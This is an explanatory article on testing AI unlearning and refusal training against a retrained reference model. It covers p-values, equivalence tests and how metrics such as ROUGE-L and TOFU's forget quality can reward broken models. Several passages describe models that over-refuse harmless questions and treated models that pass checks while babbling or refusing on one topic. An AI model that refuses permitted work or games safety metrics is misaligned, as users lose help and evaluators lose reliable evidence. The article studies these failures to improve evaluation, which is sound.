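# Equivalence Testing of AI Safety Interventions Against a Retrained Reference Model

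## What do these interventions change, and what is the retrained model for?

Equivalence testing is a method from clinical statistics for showing that two treatments differ by less than a small amount chosen in advance. In AI safety, evaluators could use it to check a model that a developer has altered to make it less harmful. They would compare the altered model with a second model, trained the same way but without the unwanted data, and pass the altered one if the two behave nearly alike. Most safety evaluations instead take one score, such as the share of dangerous questions a model answers correctly, and treat a lower score as safer.

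### Unlearning, refusal training and capability removal

A machine-learning model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the model does well on its training examples. The influence of any one example is spread through the weights, so it cannot be deleted like a row in a table. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence.

Suppose a company trains a model to guess people's ages from photographs, and some of the people pictured later ask the company to delete their data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on this case at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which drew nearly 1,200 teams. Such requests have some legal force. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) cites the European Union's "right to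 be forgotten", under which people can ask an organisation to remove their data from its records. But a model already trained on the data keeps the information after the records are deleted. Unlearning is meant to produce a model that behaves as though the company had never used the photographs and still guesses ages well.

Refusal training is meant to make a chat model refuse harmful requests and fully answer harmless ones. Asked how to make a bomb, such a model will typically reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). The training targets the model's behavior, and the model may still contain the knowledge needed to make a bomb. Harmful and harmless requests are also hard to tell apart. When Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the company's o3 model two wordings of the same technical question about igniting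 a pyrotechnic charge, it fully answered the neutral one and refused the one that sounded more sinister. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore moved to "safe-completions", training that grades the answer instead of sorting the request. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an answer earns nothing if it is unsafe and little if it is useless.

Capability removal aims to remove a particular ability from a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports removing Spanish from models that read English and Spanish, as a harmless stand-in for removing knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. The models had 64 and 254 million weights, which is too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot did something similar at full scale in October 2026, removing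 cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures.

Moonshot filtered the data before training. Others try to remove an ability from a finished model, mainly because filtering is difficult and retraining is prohibitively expensive (*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, 2025). Both approaches are meant to produce a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge but keeps everything else.

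Researchers often call all three interventions "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified set of training data. They argue that refusal and knowledge suppression pursue goals defined by a policy, and so need other baselines. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make a similar distinction but call the deletion of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues' usage is more convenient here because data deletion is the intervention with a definite standard of success.

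### The original model, the treated model and the retrained reference

That standard involves three models. The *original model* is the company's model before the intervention, trained on all its data. The *treated model* is the model after the intervention, and its safety is in question. The *retrained reference* is a model that the company trains from scratch, using the same procedure, on the data left after removing the unwanted part. The unwanted part is called the *forget set*, and the rest is the *retain set*. If 500 of the age predictor's 30,000 photographs belong to people who have asked for deletion, those 500 form the forget set and the other 29,500 form the retain set.

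For data deletion, the retrained reference is the natural target. People who withdrew their photographs want a model that was not influenced by those photographs. The retrained reference was trained without them, so it shows what would have happened if the company had never used the data. Even *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), which argues for a different goal, describes the retrained model as the field's "de facto gold standard".

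A retrained reference model can still perform well on the forget set. A retrained age predictor will still guess the age of many of the people who withdrew, because it has learned from thousands of other faces what a forty-year-old looks like. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues quantify the effect of training on a particular example with a standard measure from earlier work on memorisation. It is the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in its training data, minus the same probability when it was not. If the original model guessed a given face correctly 95% of the time and a retrained one 70% of the time (the figures are invented), the photograph would account for 25 points, and successful unlearning would bring the original model down to 70%. A treated model that got the face right only 20% of the time would have overshot by 50 points, so the treatment must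 have done something other than delete the photograph's influence. Unusual examples can account for much more of the score. If somebody had labelled a photograph of a cat "chair", a model would give that answer only because it had trained on the mistake, so almost the whole score would be due to the example.

The Kimi figures can be read the same way, with some caution. Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to a retrained reference, since Moonshot trained it with the cyber data filtered out, and it still scored 81%. Some of that score may come from material the filter missed, and some presumably comes from general programming skill. But a developer who modified the unfiltered version after training until it scored 30% would have made a model quite unlike one never trained on the data.

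Matching the reference can also mean losing an ability the model's owner would like to keep. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model without permission on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and must now make it unlearn them. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a retrained reference would lack that improvement, so the treated model must lose it too. Blocking only the problems in the forget set would not be enough.

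The right reference is less obvious for the other two interventions, capability removal and refusal training, and choosing one is a separate question. Capability removal would require a model trained without any examples of the capability, but developers can seldom list them all. Refusal training has no evident forget set.

### What exact unlearning means

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Retraining twice on the same data with different seeds yields slightly different models, so "the same as the retrained model" cannot mean a match with one particular retrained model.

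The formal definition gets round this by comparing distributions, that is, the whole range of models a procedure can produce together with how probable each of them is. Write D for the full training data, F for the forget set, R for the retain set, A for the training algorithm and U for the unlearning algorithm. In the form that *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) gives, with the symbols adapted, unlearning is exact if and only if

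P(U(D, F, A(D))) = P(A(R))

where P stands for the distribution over models. On the left, someone trains an original model on everything and then unlearns the forget set. On the right, someone trains on the retain set alone. If each side repeated its procedure a great many times, the two collections of models would be statistically identical, and no one handed a single model could do better than chance at telling which side it came from. Mercuri and colleagues state the condition for outputs instead: for every input, the treated model's answer must have the same distribution as the retrained model's. That is a somewhat weaker condition, and it concerns things an evaluator can observe.

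Retraining from scratch trivially meets the definition, but practical methods try to avoid it because training a modern deep-learning model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. The organisers of the NeurIPS competition cut off any entry that ran for more than roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. Nearly all practical methods are therefore approximate. Yoon and colleagues define approximate unlearning as keeping some measure of distance between the two distributions within a chosen tolerance, but they do not specify the measure or the tolerance. Both must be chosen before anyone can say that a treated model is close enough, and measuring the distance then requires statistics.

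### Comparing two models on 100 questions

Suppose an evaluator asks two models 100 questions about dangerous chemistry. The original model answers 70 correctly and the treated model 55. This 15-point gap might be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a different 100 questions would have given different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p on n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 4.6 points for the original model and 5.0 for the treated one. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.8 points.

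The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test, usually that there is no difference, which here means that the two models would score the same over the whole pool. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. A gap of 15 points is 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.027. Evaluators commonly set a cut-off of 0.05 beforehand. Because 0.027 is below that cut-off, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant. It is a mistake to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put this first in their list of 25 common mistakes in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,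 and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found the mistake even among people with advanced training in statistics.

A *confidence interval* is often more informative. A 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, here from 1.7 to 28.3 points, and contains the differences reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% describes the method, meaning that over many evaluations, if the assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals will contain the true difference. This interval is wide enough that the treatment may have done almost nothing or may have cut the model's score by more than a third.

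The evaluator can make a type I error, which is reporting a difference that doesn't exist, or a type II error, which is missing a real one. When the null hypothesis is true, a cut-off of 0.05 produces a type I error 5% of the time. *Power* is the probability that a test reaches its positive finding when that finding is true. For the test above, it is the probability of detecting a real difference. If the true scores were 70% and 60%, an evaluator using 100 questions would get a significant result only about 32% of the time, and would need roughly 350 questions to raise that to 80%.

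The calculation above treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong. Miller recommends analyzing the difference between the models on each question, which is an easier way to gain precision. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to between 5.6 and 24.4 points. Other sources of noise widen the interval. Chat models choose their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026) warns that rerunning a single model can change its score by more than the published gap between it and a rival. The calculation also leaves out variation between training seeds, which matters when one of the two models is retrained.

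### One-sided thresholds

In practice, developers mostly don't use a reference model. They may instead use a *one-sided threshold*, a pass rule that sets only a minimum or only a maximum score, such as "accuracy on dangerous questions below 30%" or "at least 95% of harmful requests refused". Many evaluations have no explicit limit, but a change in the score in one direction still counts as an improvement. On WMDP, a widely used set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber security hazards, lower accuracy counts as success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) heads its tables of safety results "higher is better" and speaks of making sure that the model's behaviour "meets our safety bar". Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for the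 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

There are good reasons to use a one-sided threshold. It requires only one model, one set of prompts and one number, whereas a second model could require a frontier developer to repeat an enormous training run. It also fits the purpose, since someone worried about bomb instructions wants fewer of them and may not care how a hypothetical retrained model would have replied. Yoon and colleagues, who criticize the practice in unlearning research, concede that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the goal is only to control what a system discloses.

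They object that a lower score is not always better. A model retrained without the forget set may still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses everything moves away from this reference as its score falls towards zero. Developers do measure over-refusal. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and of refusals of benign ones. Measuring both is a real safeguard, but each measure still has one direction that always counts as better, and neither shows what a model trained without the unwanted data would have scored.

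Evaluators can judge safety by a low score or by closeness to a retrained reference, and the two approaches can give opposite verdicts. Suppose the reference answers 52 of the hundred chemistry questions correctly. The treated model, which answers 55, is close to the reference if the scores hold up on a larger set of questions, but it fails a rule that requires a score below 30. A second treated model that answers 24 passes the rule, although it scores 28 points below the reference, which never saw the data. It would also pass if the treatment had simply broken it.

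## How can a model that no longer works score as safe?

A *degenerate model* is one that scores well on a safety metric because it has lost a working ability. It may write gibberish, give the same reply to everything, or refuse everything. Such models are a particular problem in unlearning research because it relies mostly on what Yoon and colleagues call "output-failure metrics". An evaluator asks about the material in the forget set, compares the reply with the true answer, and counts a poor match as forgetting. But the replies of a model that cannot answer anything will also match poorly.

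### Three metrics worked by hand

TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, includes a question about the professions of one author's parents. Suppose the true answer is "Takashi Nakamura's father worked as a mechanic while his mother was a florist", which is 13 words long. A retrained reference was not trained on any text about Nakamura, so its answer would be a guess, such as "His father was a doctor and his mother was a teacher."

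ROUGE-L measures the overlap between two texts by the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here the series is the six words "father, a, his, mother, was, a". That is 6/11 of the reply and 6/13 of the true answer. The usual way of combining the two fractions gives 2 × 6/(11 + 13) = 0.50, so the reference scores 0.50 even though it gets both professions wrong. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters, using 30 models that had trained on the forget-set facts and 30 that had not. If one model is drawn at random from each group, ROUGE gives the model that trained on the facts the higher score about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

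Gibberish scores 0 because it shares no words with the true answer. A model that replies "B" to everything also scores 0, as does the refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

A second metric is the probability that the model assigns to the true answer. The evaluator feeds in the answer one word at a time, records the probability of each next word, and often takes the geometric mean so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Suppose the reference gives 0.6 to each of the eleven ordinary words and 0.01 to each profession. Its mean is (0.6¹¹ × 0.01²)^(1/13), or 0.32. A gibberish model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 words scores 0.00002, and the model that always says "B" scores even lower. But a model that refuses can score higher than the reference. If it opens every reply with an apology, it might give the first word, "Takashi", a probability of only 0.0001.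 Once the evaluator has supplied that word, the model might continue like the original and give each later word 0.98, which brings its mean to 0.48.

The third metric is accuracy. If each of the hundred chemistry questions has four options and the model must answer with a letter, a model that writes gibberish or refuses scores 0%, while one that always writes "B" scores about 25%.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Probability of the true answer | Accuracy |
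|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 70% |
| Retrained reference | 0.50 | 0.32 | 52% |
| Writes gibberish | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Always replies "B" | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 25% |
| Refuses everything | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0% |

An evaluator who reads each column as "lower is better" will rank all three broken models above the reference in two columns, and two of them above it in the third. The scores also depend on how answers are marked. Some evaluators don't ask for a written letter and instead take whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability. The gibberish model's score then rises to about 25%, and the refusing model's may return to 70%, because a refusal is no longer a possible answer.

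### Why unlearning breaks models

Ordinary training raises log p, the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent, a widely used unlearning method, instead lowers log p on the forget set. But log p has no minimum. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by 2.3, and cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it by another 2.3, even though the model would already hardly ever have given that answer. The gradient of log p also equals the gradient of p, divided by p, so it can grow as the answer becomes rarer.

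Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, use a loss that does have a floor, p^β log p, where β is a positive constant. It reaches its minimum of −1/(eβ) at p = e^(−1/β), and lowering p further does not reduce the loss. They compared it with plain gradient ascent on TOFU, after marking exactly which words in each answer carried the information to be forgotten. Their summary score subtracts the percentage drop on retained questions from the percentage drop on forgotten ones. Plain gradient ascent scored 39.5 and the bounded loss 86.2, so even perfect targeting did not make up for the lack of a floor.

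Without such targeting, gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in an answer, including the words that any sentence needs to be grammatical. In *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that answers questions about photographs forget that a person was born in Copenhagen. After gradient ascent, the model favoured ungrammatical openings such as "This am", but the fragments that make up "Copenhagen" tended to keep their probability, so much of the private fact remained.

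In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a model that collapsed completely. They used gradient ascent to make a small Llama model, with about a billion weights, unlearn a tenth of TOFU. When they then asked it about Nakamura's parents, it just repeated "always". One of their metrics was the truth ratio, which compares the probability of the correct answer with that of wrong ones, and which they had inverted so that lower meant better forgetting. The truth ratio, ROUGE-L and the probability of the true answer were all 0.00, which is a perfect unlearning score on each metric.

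The same metrics can also give a good score to a model that has forgotten very little. Li and colleagues treated the model with negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, and asked in which language another invented author writes. The original model had answered in a full sentence that ended with a remark about reaching a global audience. The treated model answered, "She mainly writes in English." ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original wording fell from 0.98 to 0.06, although the new answer still contained the fact. Yoon and colleagues list studies in which a little further training, or just storing the weights at lower precision, brought back information that a model had seemed to forget. A low score is therefore weak evidence that information has been removed, even when the model still works.

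Cai and colleagues guard against misreading low accuracy by reporting what the model scored before it learned any of the benchmark's data. That score shows what accuracy to expect from a model that doesn't know the forget set, though the earlier model differs from a retrained reference because it had not seen the retain set either. When they used gradient ascent to make the model forget 15% of the people in the benchmark, its accuracy was 0.0%, against 28.0% for the earlier model. They also ran a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is clean text rather than gibberish, and the average was also 0.0%.

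In the smaller task, with 10% of the people to forget, gradient ascent brought accuracy to 25.3%, almost exactly the earlier model's 25.2%. But the treated model's ROUGE score on the people it was supposed to remember had dropped from 49.7% to 20.6%. A damaged model can match the reference's score by accident, so closeness on a single measure isn't enough either.

### What the usual repairs catch

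The obvious fix is a utility floor, which requires the treated model to keep most of its general ability. The gradient-ascent model in Cai and colleagues' larger task clearly fails this requirement, since its ROUGE on the retained people fell to 0.1%. A model with subtler damage may still pass, depending on which abilities the evaluator tests.

In *SAFEERASER*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of harmful questions about images and used it to test LLaVA, an open model that reads pictures and text. The original 7-billion-weight version gave harmful answers to 64.1% of the questions. One treatment, which combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, reduced this to below 3%. GPT-4o rated the treated model's replies on the retain set at 85 out of 100, but the model's average on a group of outside benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 26.1. The model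 would have passed a utility floor measured on the retain set, because the treatment had trained it on that kind of question.

Outside benchmarks can also miss damage. Yüce and colleagues tested a method called JensUn on TOFU, and its score for forgetting minus damage, 88.3, was the second best of the methods they compared. The treated model scored 65.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 66.6% for the original, which is within the two-point drop they allowed. But their MMLU test takes the most probable of four options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. When they gave the treated model ordinary instructions, a measure of the variety in its phrasing fell from 546 to 236, and an AI judge preferred its replies to the original model's only 11% of the time, counting ties as half. The same method did no such harm to a different model on a second benchmark.

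A fluency check, the second common repair, catches a kind of collapse that an exam score misses, but it misses excessive refusal. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) proposes a "Meaningful Score" from 0 to 10, assigned by another language model, to penalise methods that collapse into gibberish. Under its instructions, a clear refusal gets 9 or 10. That makes sense for a measure of fluency, but a model that refuses every question would get nearly full marks. In Cai and colleagues' larger task, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" scored 92.1% for clean text on the forget set. The utility check caught the failure, because the model's ROUGE on the people it should have remembered fell from 50.0% before treatment to 5.2%.

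Some models refuse only inputs similar to the forget set. Chen and colleagues also test for this by pairing a question from the forget set, such as a request to explain how to carry out the activity in a picture, with a harmless picture. The Safe Answer Refusal Rate is the share of these harmless pairs that the model refuses. Preference optimisation, which trains the model to answer harmful questions with a stock refusal, raised this rate from 0% to 100%. The model had learned to refuse the wording of a question whatever the picture showed, yet its utility scores looked fine. It scored 63.7 on the outside benchmarks, compared with 64.4 before treatment, and its retain-set replies rated 85.4. Further training on the same questions with harmless pictures lowered the refusal rate to 30.3%.

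Three other treatments also had a rate of 100% on the 7-billion-weight model, although the treated models refused none of the harmful questions. Chen and colleagues describe the replies to those questions as meaningless, so the AI judge apparently counted gibberish as refusal when it marked the harmless pairs. This hardly matters for catching degenerate models, but the rate doesn't distinguish models that refuse harmless questions from models that produce gibberish.

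The third repair combines forgetting and utility in one number. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, propose S-Unlearning:

S = Ū × R̄, with R̄ = (R − 0.25)/0.75

R is accuracy on MMLU, where guessing among four options earns 0.25 on average. R̄ corrects R for guessing, so that a guesser scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. For dangerous knowledge, Ū applies the same correction to accuracy on hazardous questions and reverses the direction, so that a guesser scores 1 and an expert scores 0.

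Multiplying Ū and R̄ is better than averaging them, because a wrecked model with Ū = 1 and R̄ = 0 would average 0.5, but its product is 0. Two models in Atil and colleagues' own results scored 0.00 by this formula. One was Llama 3.1 8B treated with the method they proposed, which had scored 0.29 untreated. The other was Mistral 7B treated with an older method. Since Ū reaches zero only if a model answers every hazardous question correctly, these zeros almost certainly mean that general ability had fallen to the level of guessing.

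### A model that babbles on one topic

All these repairs work best against widespread damage. In an example with invented figures, a treated model behaves normally except on dangerous chemistry, where it produces strings of unrelated words. The evaluator takes the most probable letter as the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, so the model scores at chance on chemistry. It also loses a point on MMLU, because a few of the questions touch on the topic. The evaluator tests fluency on 200 everyday prompts, only one of which concerns dangerous chemistry. If the model gets 0 for that reply and 95 for each of the others, its average is 94.5.

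| Model | Dangerous chemistry | MMLU | Fluency on everyday prompts | S-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 65% | 95.0 | 0.21 |
| Retrained reference | 52% | 65% | 95.0 | 0.34 |
| Babbling model | 25% | 64% | 94.5 | 0.52 |

The babbling model passes any reasonable utility floor and fluency limit. It also gets the best S-Unlearning score. Its Ū is 1 − (0.25 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1 and its R̄ is (0.64 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.52, so their product is 0.52, the highest that a model with 64% on MMLU can reach. The reference has Ū = 1 − (0.52 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.64 and R̄ = 0.53, for a product of 0.34. Its score is much lower because it can still work out some of the answers.

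Unlike the babbling model, the retrained reference would answer a question about a nerve agent in coherent sentences, whether by reasoning from general chemistry, guessing, or replying "I don't know." Incoherent output on only one subject is a sign that somebody has tampered with the model on that subject.

The case is invented, but SafeEraser reports a similar one. One treatment of the 13-billion-weight LLaVA made the forget-set answers less likely while penalising changes in the model's behaviour on the retain set. The treated model gave harmful answers to about 1% of harmful questions and refused none of them. It still averaged 56.0 on the outside benchmarks, down from 67.0 before treatment, so whether it passed a utility floor would depend on how strict the floor was.

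An evaluator can catch the babbling by running the fluency check on the forget topic itself, as Cai and colleagues do. Yüce and colleagues run theirs on general instructions, where it detects a widespread collapse but is unlikely to detect a local one. Moving their check to the forget topic would be an easy improvement. But a developer could then replace the babble with a polite refusal on that topic, and the model would pass again. A test on harmless neighbouring questions would catch the refusals only if the model refused those questions too.

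None of these repairs involves a retrained reference. Some unlearning papers do include one, but they treat exceeding its score as an improvement. Li and colleagues include one in their TOFU results, where a higher forgetting score counts as better. On the smallest model, the reference scores 0.58 and two treated models score 0.59. The gap is tiny and could well be noise, but under this scoring it counts as an improvement on the reference.

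*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) builds the line into a formula. Its Forget Score measures how far each metric has moved from the original model's value towards the reference's:

progress = |treated − original| / |reference − original|

The formula caps progress at 1. On dangerous chemistry, the babbling model's progress is |25 − 70| / |52 − 70| = 2.5, which is capped at 1. The reference's progress is 18/18 = 1, so the two models get the same mark even though their scores are 27 points apart. The paper reports separately on a privacy measure from the MUSE benchmark that does detect excessive unlearning.

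## Why does finding no significant difference fail to show that two models match?

Some evaluators compare the treated model with a retrained reference and count the lack of a significant difference as a match. This is unsafe because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. In the invented chemistry example, the babbling model scored 25% and the reference 52%. On only ten questions, the babbling model might get two right and the reference five. The gap is 30 points with a standard error of 20, so the p-value is 0.14 and the difference is not significant. Under this rule, the babbling model would pass. On a hundred questions, with 25 and 52 correct answers, the p-value would be below 0.0001.

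Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of a match is a mistake statisticians call accepting the null hypothesis. A difference test starts by assuming that the two models are the same and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. This gives researchers who hope to report a difference a reason to run a strong experiment, but developers who hope to report a match are more likely to pass if they test the models on fewer questions. Equivalence tests such as TOST remove this incentive to test less by starting from the assumption that the models differ.

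### How TOFU scores forgetting

The best-known score of this kind in unlearning is "forget quality". Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced it with their benchmark in *TOFU*, and researchers still reported it in 2026. The benchmark has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They took trained language models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on all 4,000 questions and answers. An unlearning method must then remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, so the forget sets hold 40, 200 or 400 questions. The reference is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes far less compute than training a language model from scratch.

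For each question in the forget set, the evaluator calculates a *truth ratio*:

R = (average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) / P(true answer | question)^(1/length)

The exponent gives the geometric mean probability per token. The true answer is a paraphrase, because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. For example, one question is what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrased answer is that her primary literary genre is historical fiction, and a wrong answer is that it is romance. Suppose the original model gives the true answer a probability of 0.60 per token and the wrong ones 0.15 on average, for a truth ratio of 0.25. A reference model that was not trained on text about Montenegro might give 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.90.

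The evaluator now has one ratio per question from each model and compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For any cut-off t, let F(t) be the share of a model's ratios that are at or below t. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two models' shares at any cut-off:

D = max over t of |F_treated(t) − F_reference(t)|

If 18 of the treated model's 40 ratios are below 0.8, against 12 of the reference's, and no other cut-off gives a bigger gap, then D = 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Maini and colleagues chose this test over a t-test because it compares the whole spread of ratios and not just the averages. With n questions, the p-value is roughly

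p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

in the form given by Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. Forget quality is simply this p-value. A higher value counts as better forgetting, and a value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

In their appendix, Maini and colleagues describe the score as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same. Greenland and colleagues put this misreading of p-values first in their list.

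### The same distance can pass or fail

The number of questions appears in the exponent, so it strongly affects the score. The table shows the score for a distance of 0.15 on each of TOFU's three forget sets, and the largest distance that would still pass on each.

| Questions in the forget set | p-value when D = 0.15 | Largest D that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.135 |
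| 400 | 0.00025 | 0.095 |

The simple formula gives 0.81 for the first row, but the exact calculation, which matters on small sets, gives 0.77. A treated model can be three times as far from the reference on the smallest set as on the largest and still pass.

Since n is known, the same formula converts a published p-value back into a distance. Maini and colleagues compared their reference models with a plain Llama-2 model that had not been fine-tuned on any of the authors in the dataset. They expected high p-values because this model had never seen the forget set either.

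| Questions | p-value | KS distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.145 |
| 400 | 0.0031 | 0.127 |

The score is best where the measured distance is largest. Part of the 0.25 is probably noise, since small samples from identical models also differ, but an evaluator can't tell noise from a real gap with only 40 questions. If the true distance between two models were 0.20, a test on 40 questions would usually pass them, while a test on 200 would fail them most of the time.

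The sample size also affects comparisons between methods. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) proposes GUARD-IT, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and alters its internal activity when a question resembles the forget set. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, GUARD-IT's forget quality was 0.92 on the 40-question set and 0.0043 on the 200-question set. The distance rose only from 0.125 to 0.175, a much smaller change than the scores suggest. Had it stayed at 0.125, the extra questions alone would have lowered the score to 0.088. Turani and colleagues recognise the problem and write that forget quality measures "detectability rather than magnitude".

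Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because a developer could fail with a perfectly good model by testing it thoroughly. Two of Maini and colleagues' reference models, neither of which had seen the 200 questions in the middle-sized forget set, were 0.06 apart on those questions, with a p-value of 0.87. If 0.06 were their true distance, they would fail with a little over 1,000 questions. Two retrained models are rarely identical, so a difference test will tell them apart if it has enough questions.

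Even models that match perfectly need not get high p-values. When the null hypothesis is true and the samples are independent, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of all perfect matches would score below 0.5, and there is no reason to prefer a score of 0.9 to one of 0.4. Maini and colleagues' six comparisons between pairs of references all gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, much higher than an even spread would usually produce. This is probably because both models answer the same questions. A question that gives one reference a high truth ratio tends to give the other a high one too, so their distributions are closer than those of two independent samples would be. The standard KS test doesn't account for this, so it is more lenient than the 0.05 cut-off implies.

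### How a collapsed model can match the reference

Forget quality doesn't reliably rule out a model that produces gibberish, even though it compares the model with a working reference. The truth ratio divides one probability by another, so anything that lowers both by the same factor cancels out. In the Montenegro example, the reference gave the wrong answers a probability of 0.27 per word and the true answer 0.30. A damaged model whose probabilities were both 10,000 times lower would almost never write any of these answers, but its truth ratio would still be 0.90.

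Maini and colleagues warned that a model producing gibberish can have the same truth ratios as the reference. Their appendix even lists this as desirable: a good score should give a high p-value on the forget set when the reference is compared with a model whose weights are random. This makes some sense, because a random model has no knowledge of the forget set to leak. But a random model also cannot write a sentence, so retraining without a few authors would not produce one.

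The random model failed the forget-quality test, with p-values of 0.0005 on 40 questions, about 3 × 10⁻¹³ on 200 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on 400. A model that gave every word the same probability would have a truth ratio of exactly 1 on every question. The reference's ratios vary, and at least half of them would be on one side of 1, so the KS distance would be at least 0.5. A random model is presumably close to this. On the 40-question set, the original model, which had trained on everything, also scored 0.0005. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low forget quality whether a model remembers the forget set or has stopped working.

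A collapsed model can pass, but only if its ratios vary between questions in roughly the way the reference's do. Turani and colleagues tested 15 configurations of existing methods on the 3-billion-weight Llama and the 40-question set, and only one, PDU, passed, with a forget quality of 0.58. But a clean-text classifier gave PDU's answers on the forget set an average score of 0.42, against 0.90 for the original model, and Turani and colleagues count anything below 0.50 as a collapse. PDU's forget quality of 0.58 corresponds to a KS distance of 0.175, the same distance at which GUARD-IT, still writing fluently, failed on 200 questions.

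Maini and colleagues' safeguard is to report forget quality together with model utility, a combined measure of performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. PDU also passes this check, with a utility of 0.64 compared with 0.67 for the original model. GRUN-NPO, a method that learns when to intervene and so can leave unrelated questions alone, is a clearer case. On the same model and forget set, it also had a forget quality of 0.58, and its utility matched the original model's 0.67, but its clean-text score on the forget set was just 0.07. It is a real counterpart of the babbling model and passes both of TOFU's measures. It fails on the 200-question set, with a p-value of 0.001, although its distance there is 0.195, not much more than the 0.175 that passed on 40 questions.

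Testing on more questions won't always reveal that a model has collapsed. Block and colleagues used RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations of the forget set, to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using five different seeds. All five treated models had a utility of 0.000, yet all five passed on 200 questions, with p-values from 0.39 to 0.63. The KS distances were only 0.075 to 0.09, so these models really were close to the reference in their truth ratios. Reversing the burden of proof would not solve this problem by itself, since an equivalence test with a reasonably wide margin and enough questions could pass them too. The evaluator also needs a measurement that differs between broken and working models.

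The way Block and colleagues chose the settings may have contributed. For each method, they tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest forget quality, because selecting for utility could return the original model. That worry was sensible, but the search then had no penalty for a broken model.

Other collapsed models fail the test badly. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) also applied RMU to an 8-billion-weight Llama and tested it on TOFU's 200-question set. Their treated model also had a utility of 0.000, but its forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gradient ascent scored even lower in both their results and Turani and colleagues', at about 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹. This is the lowest value possible on 200 questions, and it means that the model's truth ratios did not overlap with the reference's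 at all. Forget quality therefore detects some collapsed models but not others. RMU passed in one study and failed in another, though both reported a utility of zero.

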